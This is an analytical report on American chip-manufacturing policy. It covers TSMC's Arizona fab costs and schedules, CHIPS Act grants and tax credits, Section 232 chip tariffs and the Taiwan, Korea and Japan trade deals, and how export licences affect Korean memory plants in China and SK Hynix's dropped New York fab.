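Wei said in October that TSMC had sent a team to Texas to assess sites. He was also discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, and said TSMC would have to run any plant it took part in. Neither the site visit nor the Terafab discussions commit TSMC to spending anything on a new fab.

### The cost of building in America

TSMC forecast in July that starting up its overseas fabs would take 2 to 3 points off its gross margin in the early stages and 3 to 4 points later. By October it had lowered its 2026 estimate to nearly 2 points because of growing scale and cost savings. It kept the forecast of 3 to 4 points for later years, when more American fabs will be starting production. Its October guidance implies 2026 sales of about $176bn, on which a 2-point loss would cost about $3.5bn a year and a 3- to 4-point loss $5bn to $7bn. These figures cover all overseas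 fabs, including those in Japan. TSMC can afford them, since it still earned a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter.

The Arizona business's profits have been uneven. They fell by 99% in one quarter of 2025, to NT$41m (US$1.3m), according to Taiwan News, which reported that investors expected Fab 2 to hold down earnings. In July 2026 Chen said Fab 1 was contributing to profits.

Buildings account for much of the extra cost. In January 2023 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much for an American fab as for one in Taiwan. He blamed labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and inexperience. TSMC has since finished two fab buildings in Arizona, so the ratio may have fallen.

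The ratio of four or five applies only to the building, so the cost of the whole fab rises by much less. If a fab in Taiwan costs 100, including 20 for the building, and machines cost the same in both countries, the American fab costs 160 to 180. The 35% tax credit, if it covered everything, would cut that to between 104 and 117, not far above the cost in Taiwan before any Taiwanese tax breaks. Higher running costs would remain for the life of the fab.

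The expensive building also makes American fabs harder to abandon after groundbreaking than Taiwanese ones. In this example the building, which the company cannot move, accounts for half or more of the American cost, against a fifth in Taiwan. The earlier example of a $20bn fab assumed a shell costing only $2bn, so the company would lose only that amount if its market closed and it stopped. If the shell cost $10bn, the company could spend another $10bn to finish a fab worth $12bn even in a closed market, so it would always finish. Building in stages would then be worth $2bn, the same as building outright, instead of $5bn. A cautious company therefore has more reason to hesitate at the pledge, before it starts the shell.

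### Schedules that moved

TSMC has moved some of its project dates earlier and others later, and other chipmakers with American awards have also revised theirs. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, which grouped the reasons for the changes into four categories: federal funding, labour, customers and environmental review. A project can fall into more than one category.

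| Project | First planned start | Later dates | Reasons that companies or officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Fab 1, Arizona | 2024 | 2025, but began in late 2024 | Too few skilled workers |
| TSMC, Fab 2, Arizona | 2026 | 2028, then third quarter of 2027 | Funding for the delay, AI demand for the acceleration |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Reports pointed to late federal funding |
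| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labour, supply chains and environmental review |

Samsung announced its Taylor plant in November 2021, before the CHIPS Act became law. In December 2023 it postponed full-scale production to 2025. By then the Commerce Department had signed preliminary terms with only one company, and Samsung did not get its final award until a year later. The award, about $4.7bn, equalled 12.8% of the expected investment in its Texas fabs, a large enough share to be worth some delay. Trade publications reported that Samsung pressed Washington to pay faster. The plant also had no big customer until July 2025, when Musk said it would make Tesla's next AI chip under a $16.5bn contract.

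TSMC also blamed uncertainty about its award when, in January 2024, it delayed Fab 2 by at least a year. Local media reported in 2022 that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, was holding back plans to build a fab in New York state until Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

**Labour.** In July 2023 TSMC said that it could not find enough people able to install equipment in its first Arizona fab. It planned to bring workers from Taiwan, Arizona's construction unions objected, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. The fab began volume production in late 2024, the year TSMC had originally planned, so the company's forecast of a delay proved too pessimistic.

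Micron announced a delay in November 2025 and told local media that it had based the new dates on how long fabs took to build elsewhere, such as TSMC's in Arizona. The county government blamed the delay on shortages of labour and supplies.

**Customers.** In February 2025 Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and in July it said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. In September it agreed to make products for use with Nvidia's AI systems, and it was still building in Ohio in June 2026. TSMC, by contrast, was bringing Fab 2 forward from 2028 to 2027, according to media reports in December 2025, and an executive credited AI demand. In October 2026 Wei moved the start slightly earlier again, but Fab 2 will still start about a year later than TSMC intended in 2022.

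Permits can determine when construction starts. Micron's site includes more than 200 acres of wetland that it wants to fill in, so the project needed a federal environmental review despite a 2024 law that exempted many subsidised fabs. Micron began construction in January 2026 and has since faced legal challenges. Amkor, a packaging company, moved its planned Arizona plant to another site after residents raised fears of water pollution, and its start date slipped from 2027 to 2028. City officials attributed the move to market demand and a larger project. When a permit is the last obstacle, work can start within hours, as it did at TSMC's Fab 3 in April 2025, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

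### How far politics explains the dates

Politics explains where these companies build better than it explains when. Without tariffs, subsidies and worries about Taiwan, TSMC would have little reason to build in America, where buildings cost several times as much. Politics also seems to explain the size of the pledges. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6bn covered about 10% of its Arizona plan when the plan stood at $65bn. Trump said in March 2025 that he would renegotiate such grants, and in June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that 4% or less seemed "more appropriate". The $100bn that TSMC added in March 2025 cut the share to 4% without changing the grant, and the July 2026 increase cut it to 2.5%. Raising the total without setting dates therefore improved TSMC's standing in Washington at little immediate cost. Micron also raised its total, but Samsung had announced no change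 by July 2026.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's July 2026 increase to the January trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC's Wei mentioned support from the federal, state and city governments, but mainly credited strong demand from American customers over many years. Both sides have an interest in their own explanation. The department wants credit for its deal, while TSMC has to persuade shareholders that it builds abroad for profit and would weaken its position in the next negotiation if it admitted that pressure works.

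Companies may well give commercial reasons for political choices, so their actions are better evidence than their explanations. Intel's Ohio plant is four years late, even though Intel has the strongest political backing of any American chipmaker, including the government's agreement to take a stake in the company. That deal also released Intel from the project milestones in its original award. This suggests that politics does not set construction dates. TSMC has meanwhile sped up in Taiwan as well as in Arizona because of demand for AI chips. In October it announced another N3 fab in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028, and American pressure gives it no reason to build there.

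Political deadlines probably influence the month in which a company breaks ground. TSMC broke ground on Fab 5 on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the cut-off for the 35% tax credit. At the campus's average of about $22bn a plant, the credit would be worth nearly $8bn. TSMC was short of capacity and might have started then anyway, but the credit gave it a very good reason not to wait until January. Ceremonies follow the political calendar even more closely. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) noted that the event coincided with Trump's hundredth day in office, though neither groundbreaking date determines when a fab will make chips.

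Firms may also respond to a policy before it becomes law, which makes its effect hard to date. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021. The Senate passed a forerunner of the CHIPS Act that month, 14 months before the act became law. Hiring early is less risky than building early, because reversing it costs a company far less than abandoning a building. A worldwide chip shortage in 2021 also gave companies a reason to recruit, so the timing alone does not prove that they were acting on the bill. But if they were, a comparison that starts in August 2022 misses part of the subsidies' effect.

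The commercial explanation also has a weakness, because customers' demand for American fabs is partly political. An analyst at UBS told Wei in July that the extra $100bn was important for securing TSMC's business in the United States, and Wei did not dispute it. Some of TSMC's American customers may want chips from Arizona because they fear a tariff or a blockade of Taiwan, and TSMC can truthfully describe their orders as customer demand.

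## Subsidies, tariffs and state shareholdings

A government that wants a fab at home can pay part of the cost, tax competing imports, or buy shares in the owner. Each tool protects the company against a different kind of loss. The table compares them using the earlier example of a $20bn fab, which is worth $32bn if its market stays open and $12bn if a government closes it, with both outcomes equally likely. The last column shows how much the company itself pays if construction costs $4bn more than planned.

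| Support, $bn | Profit, market open | Profit, market closed | Average profit | Company's part of an overrun of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −8 | 2 | 4 |
| Grant of 2 | 14 | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| 35% tax credit | 19 | −1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| State buys a tenth of the fab for 2 | 10.8 | −7.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Import duty that adds 3 to the fab's value | 15 | −5 | 5 | 4 |

With a fixed grant, the company bears any cost overruns, while a tax credit grows with the cost. A state that owns a tenth of the company bears a tenth of the loss if the market closes and receives a tenth of the gain if it stays open. Chip buyers pay for the import duty, and the company loses the benefit if a later government repeals it.

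### Grants and the tax credit

Under the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department agrees milestones with each company and reimburses its spending as it meets them. The company therefore finances the construction and bears the risk of never finishing. Once the department has made the last payment, taxpayers share the loss if the plant fails to find customers. They also share some of the gains, because a company with an award above $150m must hand over part of its profits if its cash flow beats its own forecast by an agreed margin. The Congressional Research Service calculates that about 59% of the $30.7bn awarded to 19 companies was for leading-edge logic chips, 20% for leading-edge memory and 10% for current and older generations. Two companies also received loans, worth $5.5bn in total.

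Applicants also risk never receiving the money. Every company with a final award got it within a year of signing preliminary terms. The 12 companies still without one in mid-2026 had all waited longer than that, and the administration had changed in the meantime.

The tax credit, which companies do not have to negotiate, largely removes this risk. It also moves part of the construction risk to the Treasury, which pays 35 cents of every extra dollar spent. That matters in the United States, where TSMC's finance chief once put the cost of a fab building at four to five times the Taiwanese level.

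The credit is also much larger than the grants. TSMC could earn roughly $44bn in credits on the six Arizona plants it has begun, compared with a grant of $6.6bn. That estimate assumes that each plant costs the campus average of about $22bn, that all the spending qualifies and that the first fab receives the older 25% rate. But the government cannot choose who receives the credit, so some of the money goes to plants that companies would have built anyway. The six Arizona plants that TSMC has not begun will get no credit unless Congress extends the cut-off of 31 December 2026.

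### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Intel won an award of about $7.9bn in November 2024, and $5.7bn of it was still unpaid in August 2025. The Trump administration then agreed to pay that sum quickly, and to provide another $3.2bn under a programme for secure military chips, in return for 9.9% of the company. The $8.9bn total valued Intel at about $90bn. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

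The agreement changed the risks for both sides. Under the grant, Intel would have received the $5.7bn only by building the plants the state had asked for, so the state's risk was largely limited to those plants. As a shareholder, the state gains or loses with the whole company, including its chip designs. It also released Intel from the project milestones, so Intel keeps the money even if the delayed Ohio plant never opens.

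Intel's other shareholders gave up almost a tenth of the company for money that Intel already had a conditional claim to. Selling shares at a fair price does not make a company richer, so Intel's gains were faster payment, freedom from the milestones and probably some goodwill in Washington. These gains may not last, since Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a future administration could void the arrangement.

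The government has not applied the model to every recipient. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. In January 2026 USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, received a non-binding offer of $277m in CHIPS Act money and up to $1.3bn in loans in return for shares.

### A chip tariff in two phases

In December 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reported to President Trump that chip imports threatened national security. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), adopted a two-phase plan.

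Phase one combines trade negotiations with a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and some products that contain them. It exempts imports for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and public bodies, and for consumer and industrial uses outside data centres. The proclamation also rules out the usual refund for re-exported goods, so the duty still applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. After the negotiations, phase two would impose a "significant" duty on chips in general, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips, with reductions for companies that invest in American production.

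The data-centre exemption is by far the most valuable. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the US imported $143.2bn of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected almost no duty on them. At 25%, the duty could have reached $36bn. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated in June that ending the exemption would cost the American economy about $90bn a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450bn of planned capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but the size of the potential duty makes a large loss plausible.

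Phase two had not begun by early December 2026. Lutnick was due to give Trump an update on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, but Stan found at the end of August that the department had published nothing. On 2 September Lutnick said that the administration was drafting a "targeted" and "thoughtful" chip tariff, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported that the tariff could also cover consumer electronics and data-centre equipment that contain chips. The Korean news site iNews24 noted on 3 September that Lutnick had given no rate, date or list of products.

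Companies also do not know what would exempt them from the tariffs. The Korea Times reported that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing, but in Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, the exemption is for companies that commit to American manufacturing. If commitment is enough, a company could avoid the tariffs with a pledge, but if the rule requires production, a company with a half-built fab would pay until it opened.

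South Korea's memory makers could lose the most from a strict definition of production. In August SK Hynix began building a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana, at a cost of more than $4bn, but it makes its memory wafers in Asia. Samsung's Texas fabs make logic chips. Whether packaging counts as production could therefore determine how much duty each company pays.

### The deal with Taiwan

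On 15 January 2026, the day the first duty took effect, Taiwan and the United States agreed a trade deal that cut the general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Under the deal, Taiwanese chip and technology companies would invest at least $250bn in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250bn in credit guarantees. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* links tariffs to geopolitical alignment more directly than most official documents do. It says the United States promised favourable treatment under the chip tariff "taking into account Taiwan's economic and national security alignment".

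The guarantees move risk to the investor's home government. If a Taiwanese supplier borrows to build in Arizona and fails, Taiwan's taxpayers repay the guaranteed part of the loan, while the building remains in the United States. TSMC can borrow cheaply without guarantees, so they probably matter most to its smaller suppliers.

Taiwan's promise to invest $250bn in the US chip sector is loosely defined. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026) reported that the agreement set no timetable and let companies set the pace. It was also unclear whether the total included money that TSMC had already pledged. TSMC's Arizona pledges, which had reached $265bn by July 2026, would exceed the target on their own. In September Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, put Taiwanese companies' investment in the United States at $55bn, which cannot include all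 of TSMC's pledges.

While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the Section 232 duty. After the fab opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times capacity.

A company building a fab that will make 20,000 wafers a month can import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. Once the fab opens, the quota drops to 30,000, but the fab adds 20,000 of its own, so the company can still supply American customers with 50,000 wafers a month without duty.

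The larger quota during construction gives the company a strong reason to start a fab but little reason to finish it. While it builds, it can get all 50,000 wafers from cheaper plants in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's terms limit the larger quota to an approved construction period, so the company's incentive to finish depends on how strictly officials set and enforce that period. By contrast, a CHIPS Act grant encourages a company to stay on schedule, because falling behind delays its payments.

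The quota would be worth a lot if phase two took effect. Suppose a wafer's chips are worth $20,000 and would otherwise face a 15% tariff, the rate for Taiwanese imports above the quota. The company would save $3,000 a wafer, or $1.8bn a year during construction and $1.1bn a year afterwards. Over four years of construction, it would save $7.2bn, about as much as the tax credit on a $20bn fab. Under the current exemptions, the quota saves nothing on AI chips for American data centres, because they are already duty-free. A company that thinks phase two has an even chance of taking effect should value the quota at about half these sums.

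After the fab opens, each wafer a company makes in the United States allows 1.5 imported ones under the quota, so the quota covers all of its American sales only if it makes at least 40% of them there. Lutnick has said that he wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to America, which is a different measure. Kung rejected that goal, and his ministry expects Taiwan to make about 80% of chips at 5 nanometres or below in 2036. Even if American fabs made the other 20%, at most half of the total could reach American buyers duty-free.

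The deal left the final rates and quotas open in January. By December, DIGITIMES's *關稅不確定性雖排除 AI轉運新規恐成新變數？* (2026) described the terms as no duty within the quota and 15% above it, with no additional duties.

### Korea, Japan and the courts

South Korea and Japan had already made their own deals in 2025, and both gave Washington far more control over the money than Taiwan did.

| Partner | Investment promised | Who chooses the projects | Promise on chip duties |
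|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $250bn from companies, plus $250bn in state guarantees | The companies, with no timetable | Duty-free quotas tied to capacity in the United States |
| South Korea | $200bn in cash and $150bn for shipbuilding | The US president, with cash capped at $20bn a year | Terms no worse than those for a partner with at least as much chip trade |
| Japan | $550bn | The US president, by January 2029 | A rate no higher than any other partner's |

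Under the memorandum of September 2025, Japan has 45 business days to provide money once the US president picks a project, and the United States may raise tariffs if Japan refuses. The two countries split the returns evenly until Japan has received an agreed sum, after which the United States takes 90%. Most of the risk falls on Japan's public lenders. The deal gives Japanese chipmakers no control over the projects and no particular reason to build fabs in America. Taiwan's deal instead gives tariff relief to the companies that build there.

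Washington's chip promise to South Korea in effect entitles it to whatever terms Taiwan obtains, provided that Washington accepts Taiwan's chip trade as comparable. Equal terms might still be worth less to Korean companies, because a quota based on new American wafer capacity gives nothing to a memory maker that has none there. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent observed in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* that negotiating before imposing a broad tariff could let partners gain an advantage over one another. The promise to South Korea formally limits that advantage, but the details of the quota could restore it.

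In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used that law for his general tariffs on most countries, including the 15% rates in all three deals. Importers were claiming refunds by the end of April, according to a customs broker's page, *Sec 232 Tariffs on Semiconductors & Their Derivatives Effective Jan 15, 2026* (Walczyk, 2026). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had therefore made concessions partly in return for relief from tariffs that the law did not authorise.

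The chip terms survived in all three deals because the chip tariff is based on Section 232, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer pointed out in *The continued utilization of tariffs to control the semiconductor industry*. Chips subject to the 25% duty were already exempt from most of the emergency tariffs, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

Washington then reimposed general tariffs under other laws. From 24 July it charged 10% on Taiwanese goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). In November it proposed a duty of up to 15% on Taiwan over excess industrial capacity, with an alternative of up to 25%. SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reported that the plan exempted chips, computers and servers, and that a hearing would follow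 in January 2027. Korean chips are also exempt from the new duties because Section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

The ruling mattered less for Taiwan than it first seemed. DIGITIMES reports that 76% of the island's exports to the United States fall under Section 232 and 24% under Section 301. TSMC pledged another $100bn for Arizona in July 2026, five months after the ruling, so the general tariff was not its reason for continuing to invest.

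### What happens after a company has built

A company that accepts any of these offers has to trust the government to keep its side once the money is spent. The risk that it will not is the hold-up problem, which the economist Oliver Williamson traced to assets that are worth much more in their present use than in any other. Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* described a political version, the "obsolescing bargain", in which countries offered mining and oil companies generous terms, then raised taxes or took shares once the mine or well was working.

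Once the $20bn fab is built, its owner is vulnerable to government demands. Suppose its market is open, so the fab is worth $32bn where it stands, and the owner could recover $8bn by selling the machines. A government could demand almost $24bn before the owner would be better off leaving. Far smaller demands can stop the company from building at all. If it expects to give up $4bn whenever the market stays open, its average profit from building falls from $2bn to zero.

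American policy in 2025 offers a partial test, because the new administration tried to reopen awards its predecessor had signed. In March Trump told Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act and said that recipients "don't spend" their awards on fabs. He then created an office whose tasks included negotiating better deals. Lutnick wanted to cap awards at 4% of a project's value, which threatened nearly every recipient because only two of the 40 projects had awards of 5% or less.

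The results were milder than the theory predicts. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or cut. TSMC and Micron got below the 4% ceiling by announcing larger investments, and Micron received an extra $275m. No other company had announced a change to its total investment, and none had given up money to meet the ceiling. Intel was the only award winner known to have given up something valuable.

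Intel partly fits Vernon's account, because much of its manufacturing is in the United States and it could not easily threaten to leave. But GlobalFoundries also has a large American fab, and it kept its award without giving up shares. Intel's weak position better explains why it gave them up. It was short of customers and had already delayed its Ohio plant. The government was also holding $5.7bn that Intel wanted, and this unpaid money gave Washington more power than Intel's existing fabs did.

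Companies can protect themselves from poor treatment by a host government if they leave part of their promised investment unbuilt. TSMC has yet to start six of its promised Arizona plants, and the US government would put those at risk if it treated the first six badly. This protection weakens as the campus fills up, so a test of it in 2025, when one fab was running, is weak evidence of how well it will work in the 2030s. The tax credit is safer for a company than an unpaid grant, because Congress would have to change the law to withdraw it, and Congress seldom takes back credits for work already under way.

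Hyperscalers may be more exposed than chipmakers. They have put hundreds of billions of dollars into American sites that they cannot move, and they need new chips about every five years, most of them from Taiwan. The commerce secretary's review could end their tariff exemption after they have built. Bernstein estimates that a Rubin rack costs $7.5m, so a 25% duty would add as much as $1.9m. Their best defence, like TSMC's, is that Washington wants them to keep building.

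### Do tariffs bring fabs?

The strongest argument for a chip tariff is that subsidies help to pay for fabs but do not bring in customers. Intel delayed its subsidised plant in Ohio for lack of demand, and Samsung's in Texas had no major customer until 2025. A tariff gives buyers a reason to choose domestic chips by making imported ones more expensive. It also costs the Treasury nothing and can influence companies that never apply for a grant.

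A 15% duty could cover even a large cost disadvantage in Arizona. TSMC's gross margin is 66.4%, so its production cost is about 34 cents per dollar of sales. A 15% duty on that dollar is 15 cents, or about 45% of the production cost. This assumes that TSMC's figures are typical of AI chips. The duty would also have to last for much of the fab's life, and a president can remove a Section 232 duty by proclamation.

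The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that chip tariffs would cost too much. Its June 2026 paper, *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*, estimated that a 25% duty on all chips would reduce American output by more than $58bn in the first year and by $1.6tn over ten years. A 50% duty would reduce it by $122bn and $4.4tn. American plants make only 12% of the world's chips and most new fabs are years from opening, so buyers would have to keep importing and pay more. Memory prices had already risen 90% in the first quarter of 2026. ITIF wants Washington to drop the tariffs, or at least to give companies that build data centres the same relief as those that build fabs.

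ITIF's figures are for a tariff that nobody has proposed in exactly that form. The administration plans to exempt companies that manufacture in the United States, and the Taiwanese quota alone would spare a large share of advanced chips. But phase two could also cover servers, phones and chipmaking machines, which ITIF leaves out. A duty on machines would raise the cost of the American fabs the tariff is meant to encourage. ITIF does not estimate what a domestic supply of chips would be worth in a war or blockade, which is the government's stated reason for the tariff. Its objection about timing is harder to answer, because a duty imposed in 2027 would raise prices at once, while a fab begun that year would not make many chips until about 2030.

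An announced tariff that starts later, or a quota that applies during construction, avoids some of that cost. The administration has in practice used the tariff threat this way since January. Importers have paid the duty on so little AI hardware that any effect on fab building so far must come from what companies expect. Those expectations have coincided with the largest rise in chip demand in the industry's history, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

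The location of TSMC's new plants can help separate the effect of tariff threats from that of AI demand. AI demand should lead TSMC to build faster everywhere, while a tariff threat should raise the American share of its new capacity. TSMC plans many more American plants than it did in 2024, but it is also building 13 in Taiwan. Orders and installation dates for machines at each site would be much better evidence than announced totals.

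The effect of a broad tariff would be easier to see in older chips, such as those in cars and appliances, because the AI boom has helped them far less. A wave of new American plants for these chips would be hard to explain by AI demand. Early signs suggest no such wave. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that TSMC plans to cut production of older chips to make room for leading-edge ones, and that other large chipmakers intend similar cuts. These plans are worldwide, though, and companies may be waiting to see whether phase two happens before they commit to American plants. Researchers could also use Handley and Limão's method from the Portuguese study, comparing products that would face different duties to infer how likely companies thought the tariff was.

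The tax credit complicates all of these comparisons, since it rewards building in America whether or not a tariff follows. Its deadline at the end of 2026 will help separate the credit's effect from the tariff's. If groundbreakings fall sharply in 2027 while AI demand stays high and the tariff threat remains, the credit was probably determining when companies started building. Some of that fall would come from companies that hurried to start in 2026, so it would take two or three years to learn whether the credit had led to more fabs or only earlier ones.

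## Plants and sales that depend on export licences

Licence exposure is the part of an asset's value that a foreign government can remove by refusing a licence. It differs from tariff exposure, which is the cost that a duty adds to sales that still go ahead, because an export control can stop a sale.

A refused export licence can cost a maker of advanced chips much more than a duty, because the chips cost little to make relative to their price. TSMC's production cost is about 34 cents per dollar of sales, which leaves a gross profit of 66 cents. A chipmaker with the same costs would keep 41 cents of that profit if it paid the whole of a 25% duty itself. If a government refused the licence, the chipmaker would lose all 66 cents. If it had already made the chips and no one else wanted them, it would also lose the 34 cents it spent making them.

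Nvidia needs permission to sell its chips to China, and the memory plants that South Korean companies run there need permission to receive American machines and parts. A plant is harder to protect than a product because its owner cannot redirect it to another customer. The $20bn fab in the earlier example was worth $32bn with its market open and $12bn with it closed. If a foreign government decided whether that market stayed open, the fab's licence exposure would be the difference, $20bn, as much as it cost to build.

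### Memory plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix built or bought their Chinese plants before Washington restricted exports of chipmaking machines in October 2022. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to pay $9bn for Intel's factory in Dalian and took control shortly before the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Dalian makes NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off and is used for storage in data centres. DRAM is faster working memory, which chipmakers also use to build high-bandwidth memory.

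| Company | Plant | What it makes | Weight in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Dalian | NAND | 40–45% of its NAND output in 2025 |
| SK Hynix | Wuxi | DRAM | 35–40% of its DRAM output in 2025 |
| Samsung | Xi'an | NAND | Roughly 35–40% of its NAND output |
| TSMC | Nanjing | Logic chips at 16 and 28 nanometres | About 2.4% of revenue in 2024 |

The SK Hynix shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce. Ma (2026) reported them in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Industry estimates for Samsung vary by a few percentage points.

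Washington first gave these plants one-year waivers. In 2023 it gave the Korean companies "validated end user" status, a permission with no expiry date to bring in American machines. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the status on 31 December, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". Yearly licences with limits on quantity replaced it. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reports that the licences cover certain equipment but not machines that would upgrade a plant's technology or add capacity. SK Hynix obtained its approval for 2026 but was still negotiating the one for 2027 in early November.

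Both changes reduce the value of a plant. Suppose a plant earns $2bn this year and could run for 15 years, but closes if Washington refuses to allow its supplies. The owner might put the chance of refusal at 2% a year under a standing permission and 10% under yearly licences. If the plant cannot upgrade, its earnings also fall by 10% a year as rivals bring out cheaper memory.

| Expected earnings over 15 years, $bn | Upgrades allowed | No upgrades |
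|---|---|---|
| Standing permission, 2% yearly chance of refusal | 26 | 14 |
| Yearly licence, 10% yearly chance of refusal | 16 | 10 |

The Korean plants have in effect moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right. On these assumptions the move costs $16bn, and the ban on upgrades alone does slightly more damage than the switch to yearly licences. The 10% is a guess and may be too high, since Washington renewed the permissions for 2026 and a real plant would keep running for a while on the machines it had. But the example explains why SK Hynix has pressed so hard for expansion and newer technology at Dalian, as well as a longer licence.

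Samsung and SK Hynix are still investing in their Chinese plants. SK Hynix invested more than 1tn won ($700m) in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025, with spending up 102% and 52% respectively. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are raising equipment spending on their existing Chinese NAND lines through 2027. This is rational if they expect the rules to tighten, because a company that waits could lose the right to buy machines, while those it already has would keep working at least until they need parts it cannot get. It is less clear how the companies can upgrade lines under licences that exclude upgrades. They may be relying on machines that arrived under the old permissions, on equipment from other countries, or on a narrow reading of "upgrade".

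Samsung and SK Hynix have also tested Chinese tools, which cost 20–30% less than Western ones, as protection against further limits on the export and servicing of American machines, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Yet *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) describes the two companies replacing Chinese tools and materials with Korean and American ones. Both reports could be true if the companies want Chinese tools for their Chinese plants and as few as possible elsewhere. Using two sets of suppliers costs more than using one, and a count of refused licences would not include this cost.

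Chipmakers can also depend on Chinese export licences. A draft Chinese rule would require Beijing's approval to export the technology for bonding wafers together in advanced NAND, but would not restrict finished chips. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly arranged to license patents for this technology from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, finds that the rule could put those deals at risk. If it takes effect, both the US and China will be able to delay the Korean companies' next generation of NAND.

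TSMC has much less at stake than SK Hynix, which would lose close to half of its NAND if it lost Dalian. TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its standing permission on the same day as the Korean plants, and TSMC said at the start of 2026 that Washington had granted it a yearly licence. The plant makes chips several generations behind the leading edge. TSMC expects sales to grow by 44% in 2026, so less than a month of growth would make up for losing all of Nanjing's sales.

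### A New York investment that depended on Dalian

Solidigm, the American NAND subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45bn on two fabs in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100bn over time. SK Hynix wanted to pay for them partly with profits from Dalian, China, where its second plant has an empty clean room. Filling that room with American machines required an export licence. Solidigm made the New York project conditional on the licence, and its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August.

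SK Hynix and the Commerce Department disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix argued that it would be putting machines in an existing room, not building a new plant. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, held that Washington did not want more American machines sent to China to upgrade or expand capacity. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive its limits on outbound investment, and the Treasury chose to wait for Commerce. Commerce never formally refused the licence, but on 4 December 2026 it still had not granted it, and Solidigm dropped the New York plan, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

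Besides the missing licence, one of Reuters' sources blamed the NAND market, where prices fell across all product lines in November. TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. SK Hynix had already suspended plans to raise money for new fabs by listing Solidigm on an American stock exchange. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) reports that Anthony Picente, the executive of the county that includes Marcy, mentioned both the missing licence and the approaching end of the federal tax credit.

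A slump in 2027 should not by itself stop a plant that would open years later, but it makes the plant harder to finance, which made the Dalian profits more important. By not starting in time, the company also gave up a 35% credit that would have been worth almost $16bn if all $45bn had qualified. A licence in October would probably have kept the project going, but it is much less certain that it would have led to two finished fabs.

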